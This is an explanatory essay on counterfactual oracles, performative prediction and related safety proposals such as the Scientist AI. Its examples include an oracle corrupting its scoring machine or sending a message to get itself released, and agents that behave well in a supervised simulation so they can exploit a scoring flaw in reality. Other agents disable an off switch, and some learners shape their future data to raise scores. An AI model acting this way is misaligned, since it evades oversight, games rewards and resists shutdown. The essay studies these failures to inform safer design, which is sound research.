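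Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecast, the companies make profits of 0 to 25. If people do read it, a company makes 70% of what it would have made, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The network learned only from erased forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero. Even then, each public forecast still missed by 30% of what the company would have made, giving a mean squared error of about 19.

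A forecast of 10.5 for the same company would have come true, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of public forecasts would aim for that figure. The counterfactual oracle gives up this kind of accuracy, which may or may not be a loss, depending on the question. Holtman points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will turn out false, because they intend to act on the predictions. For example, someone who asks which dams will fail wants to know which would fail if nobody repaired them.

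The questions must also have answers that the automatic system can check after an erasure. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, somebody has to try the treatment even when the oracle's answer was erased. Otherwise the oracle has no reason to answer such questions usefully when people do read its answers.

Another way to separate a forecast from its effects is to make it conditional on what people do. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a Covid-19 example in which policymakers will impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above one half, and distancing will prevent those infections. A high forecast therefore leads to few infections and a low one to many, so no single probability is accurate. But a forecaster can correctly say that there will be many infections without distancing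 and few with it. This works if the forecast affects infections only through the policy. If a frightening forecast also makes people stay at home voluntarily, it still influences the outcome it predicts.

Designers can also confine the erasures to a hypothetical world. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the oracle with two linked causal graphs, one for the actual world and one for a world where nobody reads the answer. Only the second contains the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the first. In Holtman's version, erasures happen only in the planning world. His users never lose an answer, but without real erasures they have no data for checking the model's predictions about the unread world. Armstrong and Gorman's game designers had the same problem, since they lacked data on players who had faced the mace but ranked the weapons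 as before.

### Whether the oracle would try to control its score

After an erasure, a machine alone determines the oracle's reward. If some answer could corrupt that machine, the oracle would have a strong incentive to give that answer, and no human would see it. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the machine can't be manipulated.

This is fairly plausible if the machine is simple. The oracle could answer with a number from 0 to 99.99, and the machine could get the real figure from a source chosen in advance and subtract one from the other. There are only 10,000 possible answers, so engineers could test the machine on every one. They couldn't do this for an oracle that writes essays, and a machine clever enough to mark essays would probably be easier to fool. The oracle must also have no other way of acting. If it could reach the stock market through an internet connection, it could move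 a share price towards its forecast even after its answer had been erased.

Another assumption is that the oracle cares only about its reward for the present question. Suppose an honest answer earns 1 after an erasure, and the oracle will answer 1,000 questions. Its expected total from honest answers is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. Now suppose it could answer the first question with a message that gets it released, after which it would give itself a reward of 1 for every later question. Sending the message gives up an expected 0.01 on the first question, but people read it with probability 0.99, so it is worth about 0.99 × 999 ≈ 989. An oracle that cared about the total would send it.

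A natural reply is that designers choose the reward, so they can make it end with the question and train the oracle on that reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke accordingly limit their claims to tasks divided into separate episodes. But some of the experiments below show that training a system to optimize only for the present is harder than it sounds.

Even an oracle that cares only about the present question might be tempted to send an escape message if it reasoned as evidential decision theory recommends. It might think that similar oracles have faced similar questions, and that if it sends the message, they probably did too. One of them may then already be free and able to rescue it before it shuts down. Its own message would not cause that escape, but would be evidence of it. An oracle that judged answers only by their effects would ignore that evidence.

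An oracle could still give a dangerous answer by accident. Early in its training it may produce almost anything, and people will read 99% of it. But a message that persuades its readers to release an AI is very hard to write, so an oracle is very unlikely to write one without trying.

### Several oracles at once

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that after an erasure, users must not ask a second oracle the same question. The first oracle would anticipate this and predict what happens when people read the second oracle's answer. It would report the average of F given its own erasure, E₁, while its users want the average given both E₁ and the second oracle's erasure, E₂.

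Users who follow this rule can still be caught out by other people's oracles. Suppose three firms each use a counterfactual oracle to forecast the same company's profit, and each oracle has its own erasure chance of 0.01. When the first oracle's answer disappears, both of the others disappear too with probability

0.01 × 0.01 = 1/10,000

In the other 9,999 cases out of 10,000, the first oracle is scored while people are reading at least one of the others.

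Investors in the company that would make 6 undisturbed might respond to the average of the forecasts they see, in the same way as before. If all three oracles start by forecasting 6, the company nearly always makes 7.8, even when one of the forecasts has disappeared, so each oracle learns to forecast 7.8. The company then makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 8.88, so they all learn to forecast 8.88, and so on until they reach about 10.5. This is the self-fulfilling forecast that an ordinary oracle would have aimed for. No oracle has influenced its own score or tried to manipulate anyone, but each has learned from the influence of the other two.

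The firms could avoid this by using the same random draw, so that all three answers are erased together one time in a hundred. That requires cooperation between rivals, who may not know about each other's oracles. If the draws were independent, all three answers would be erased together only one time in a million. An oracle that was scored only on those occasions would get a score about once every three years if it answered a thousand questions a day.

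A long run of missing answers creates a different problem. A user who gets no answer from the oracle ten times in a row will be frustrated and may start behaving strangely. If the oracle were scored only after ten erasures in a row, its answers would describe a world in which the user has had that experience.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers a related idea for a predictor that can answer questions about hypothetical situations. People commit to ignoring its output if a random number generator produces a particular number, then ask the predictor what will happen given that this number comes up. Other predictors cause trouble here too, and the paper concludes that the predictor may have to consider only worlds without powerful AI systems. Such worlds would become a poorer guide to the real one as powerful AI systems became more common.

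### Whether the unscored answers are like the scored ones

One can read an erasure as the random choice of a training episode. The designers adjust the oracle after an erased answer and leave it alone after an answer that people read. Designers usually train a system on old data and then release it, but the world changes after the release, and the old data may contain accidental patterns that don't hold elsewhere. With erasures, the training questions are a random sample of the questions people are asking now. If the oracle can't tell in advance which answers will be erased, its erased answers and the answers people read should be equally good, judged by what would have happened if nobody had read them.

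This guarantee concerns averages, so it gives little protection against rare disasters. Suppose an oracle answers 100,000 questions and gives a harmful answer to one in 10,000. With an erasure rate of 1%, people will read about ten harmful answers. But there is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 or so erased answers is harmful, in which case training will have no harmful answers to correct.

The erasures also have to be unpredictable. An oracle that could predict them would still gain nothing by manipulating readers, since any answer that people read scores zero. But it would also have no reason to answer well when it expected to be read, and training would never correct those answers. *Conditioning Predictive Models* recommends a true random number generator because a deceptive agent couldn't manipulate it, though it adds that a predictor's observations alone can't guarantee that the numbers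 are really random.

Giving a reward of zero for every answer that people read makes learning harder in practice. The zeros make no difference to a perfect maximiser, but a learner that treats each one as feedback has to find the useful signal in a hundred times as much data. The experiment with 26 companies avoided this problem because the network received no feedback on public forecasts.

Designers could get more data by also training on answers that people have read, but those data can mislead. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies predictions that change what they predict, whether for the people in the data, the wider population, or both. In the worst case, an app's existing users behave as it predicts while potential users do the opposite, so the app looks accurate on its own data but fails with everyone else. The paper proves limits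 on the resulting errors and finds a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. The counterfactual oracle makes this trade-off explicitly, by giving up all influence one time in a hundred in order to learn.

### Learners with influence that their training leaves out

Most systems have no erasures and learn by a method that doesn't account for their influence. Two sets of experiments, from 2020 and 2021, tested whether simple learners would exploit that influence anyway.

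*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) considers cases where something may replace the action an agent has chosen, as when a supervisor stops a robot. In the main test, an agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, but ends up in the other place 10% of the time. Completing the task honestly gives a reward of 0 in the simulation or 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the scoring gives 1 or 3. If the agent goes to reality, a supervisor first checks what it would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor makes it abort, for a reward of −3.

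Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms 100 times each, and every run of a given algorithm learned the same behavior. The first row shows Q-learning, the method that Armstrong and colleagues used in their gridworld. The average rewards in the last column follow from the rules of the test.

| Algorithm | What it assumes about its next action | Where it goes | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
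|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | It will take the action it rates highest | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | It will take an action drawn from its own policy | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | It will take whatever action really occurs | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Nothing, since it looks only at total reward | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

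Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa behave as if the supervisor didn't exist. Langlois and Everitt prove that both algorithms, given enough experience of every situation, learn the policy that would be best if nothing ever replaced their actions. Empirical Sarsa takes account of later interventions but not of one in the present step, so it avoids reality, where it expects to be stopped. The evolution strategy learns to behave well in the simulation so that it can exploit the flaw in reality, which gets it more reward than the average of 1.8 an honest agent would get.

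The first two algorithms score worst, but Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably the most desirable, because the supervisor can see from their failures that the scoring has a flaw. In another test, these two algorithms leave an off switch alone, while the other two learn to disable it.

However, the algorithms that leave the off switch alone fail a further test, in which the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random. They drink the whisky because they ignore any replacement of their actions, whether it comes from a supervisor's intervention or their own drunkenness. The algorithms that avoid the whisky disable the switch. Designers can get good behavior in both tests only if they can decide which changes the algorithm treats as part of its environment.

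Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested learners that could improve their later scores by changing their own future data. They call the incentive to do this hidden if the learner behaves as though it weren't there. In their simplest test, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so predicting 0 for both gives the lowest expected error on the current numbers. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero next time. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the second number and lets the learner avoid all error on the first number next time.

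In their other test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last time | 0 | 1/2 |
| Defected last time | −1 | −1/2 |

Defecting always raises the present reward by 1/2 and lowers the next one by 1. The designers want an agent that cares only about the present reward, so it should defect.

Learners trained in the ordinary way, by small adjustments, passed both tests almost every time. But when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, learners in large populations often failed. Each learner was still adjusted only to improve its present score. But learners that had made their own future easier had better scores when the copying happened, so their habits spread.

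Some learners failed even without this selection. In three of five runs, a Q-learning agent that gave no weight to future rewards kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. The agent usually repeats its last move, so most of its experience of cooperating comes just after it has cooperated, when cooperating earns 0, and most of its experience of defecting comes just after it has defected, when defecting earns −1/2. The same confusion between evidence and effect makes evidential reasoning risky for an oracle. So although Q-learning ignored the supervisor in Langlois and Everitt's tests, one can't rely on it to ignore influence in general.

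Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from its changes. Like the erasures, this makes a learner's lack of influence on its own score real. The method reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training, although with ten learners and very frequent copying, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

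It did not work well in a more realistic simulation, where a system recommends news articles and each article changes what users like and whether they come back. Population-based training made the system more accurate but also made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift occurred only in systems with an accuracy above 60%. Less accurate systems trained this way changed their users less than systems with ordinary training did. If this pattern is general, a system could pass a test for such behavior when it is weak and fail once it improves. The environments were tiny and the learners far simpler than today's, so the results are better evidence that selection can expose a hidden incentive than evidence of how often this happens.

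### The Scientist AI and its own predictions

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI", a more ambitious system than an oracle for company profits. It would form theories that explain its data and use them to calculate probabilities, without having goals of its own. People could use it for research or to judge whether another AI's proposed action is too dangerous. They recognize that its answers would still affect the world, and that several answers might each come true if it gave them. A system that could choose among such answers would have some control over events, even if accuracy were its only goal.

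The main proposed safeguard is to train the system on a fixed set of data, so that nothing it causes in the world can improve its score. The system keeps no memory from one question to the next. Users can also ask it what would happen if its answer had no effect, for instance because somebody deleted it immediately.

The erasure in such a question is only imagined. If it contradicts what the system has learned, its probability is zero, and a probability conditional on it is undefined. Any answer would then satisfy the training objective, and a hidden goal could determine which one the system gives. Bengio and colleagues suggest having a second copy of the system check whether revealing the answer would do harm. An oracle with real erasures avoids the problem, since an erasure that happens one time in a hundred doesn't contradict anything the oracle has learned.

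*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) makes a more basic objection. Once somebody has read the answer, the assumption that nobody would read it is false, so the answer describes a world other than the actual one. This is why the network's forecast of 6 missed the profit of 7.8. This is a good objection to the oracle's usefulness, at least for people who want to know what will really happen, but it has less force for somebody asking about dams. It doesn't show that the oracle is incoherent or wrong about the question it was trained on.

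Heitzig imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her company is to succeed. If the oracle announces 0.1, investors stay away and 0.1 is correct. If it announces 0.9, they invest and 0.9 is correct. He thinks an oracle shouldn't make this choice for her, and proposes that it report a set of values built by a fixed rule. The oracle starts with the probability of success if it gives no answer, adds the probability that would result from announcing that value, then adds whatever probabilities would result from announcing any selection of the values so far, and so on.

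If investors in the company with an undisturbed profit of 6 respond to the highest figure they hear, the successive values are 6, 7.8, 8.88 and so on, approaching 10.5. An oracle that reports ranges would answer "between 6 and 10.5". Heitzig proves that the smallest set of this kind always exists, and that it shrinks to a single number if the answer has no effect. This set may leave out some of the self-fulfilling values, so he also describes a larger set that includes them all but makes the answer vaguer. He notes that scoring rules, which work well for single numbers, are hard to extend to sets, so one couldn't train an oracle to give such answers just by scoring the erased ones.

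*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the Scientist AI proposal, also moves away from imagined erasures. Its system uses the do-operator to treat its own published prediction as set from outside. The system can then work out what each possible announcement would cause, including the founder's success or failure, but its training takes no account of these consequences. If several announcements would come true, a separate program chooses between them by rules that people can inspect. If none would, the program can pick one that comes close. Heitzig proposes replacing this choice with his sets.

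So this predictor, like the oracle, needs no false belief about its influence. The oracle is scored in real cases where it had no influence, while the predictor is scored only on data it had no chance to influence.

Bengio and colleagues also try to limit the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident. They prove that, under their assumptions,

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

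R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training starts, in any group of possible predictors that meet the training objective equally well. C is the most that training can multiply this share. To use invented numbers, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in the training signal favors dangerous predictors. The bound is reassuring only if both arguments are right. It also covers just one predictor, and they leave open whether several would be safe together, which is where the counterfactual oracles had problems.

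Bengio and colleagues' training rule forbids choosing between versions of a predictor by how its forecasts turned out after release. The rule is needed because, in Krueger and colleagues' results, copying the most successful learners was enough to bring out an incentive that ordinary training had kept hidden. But it would be hard to apply across generations of predictors. Bengio and colleagues allow events observed after one predictor's release to enter the data for the next, and developers will prefer designs whose forecasts have come true. If a design made its forecasts come true by influencing people, developers could end up selecting it because of that influence, even though every training run had followed the rule.
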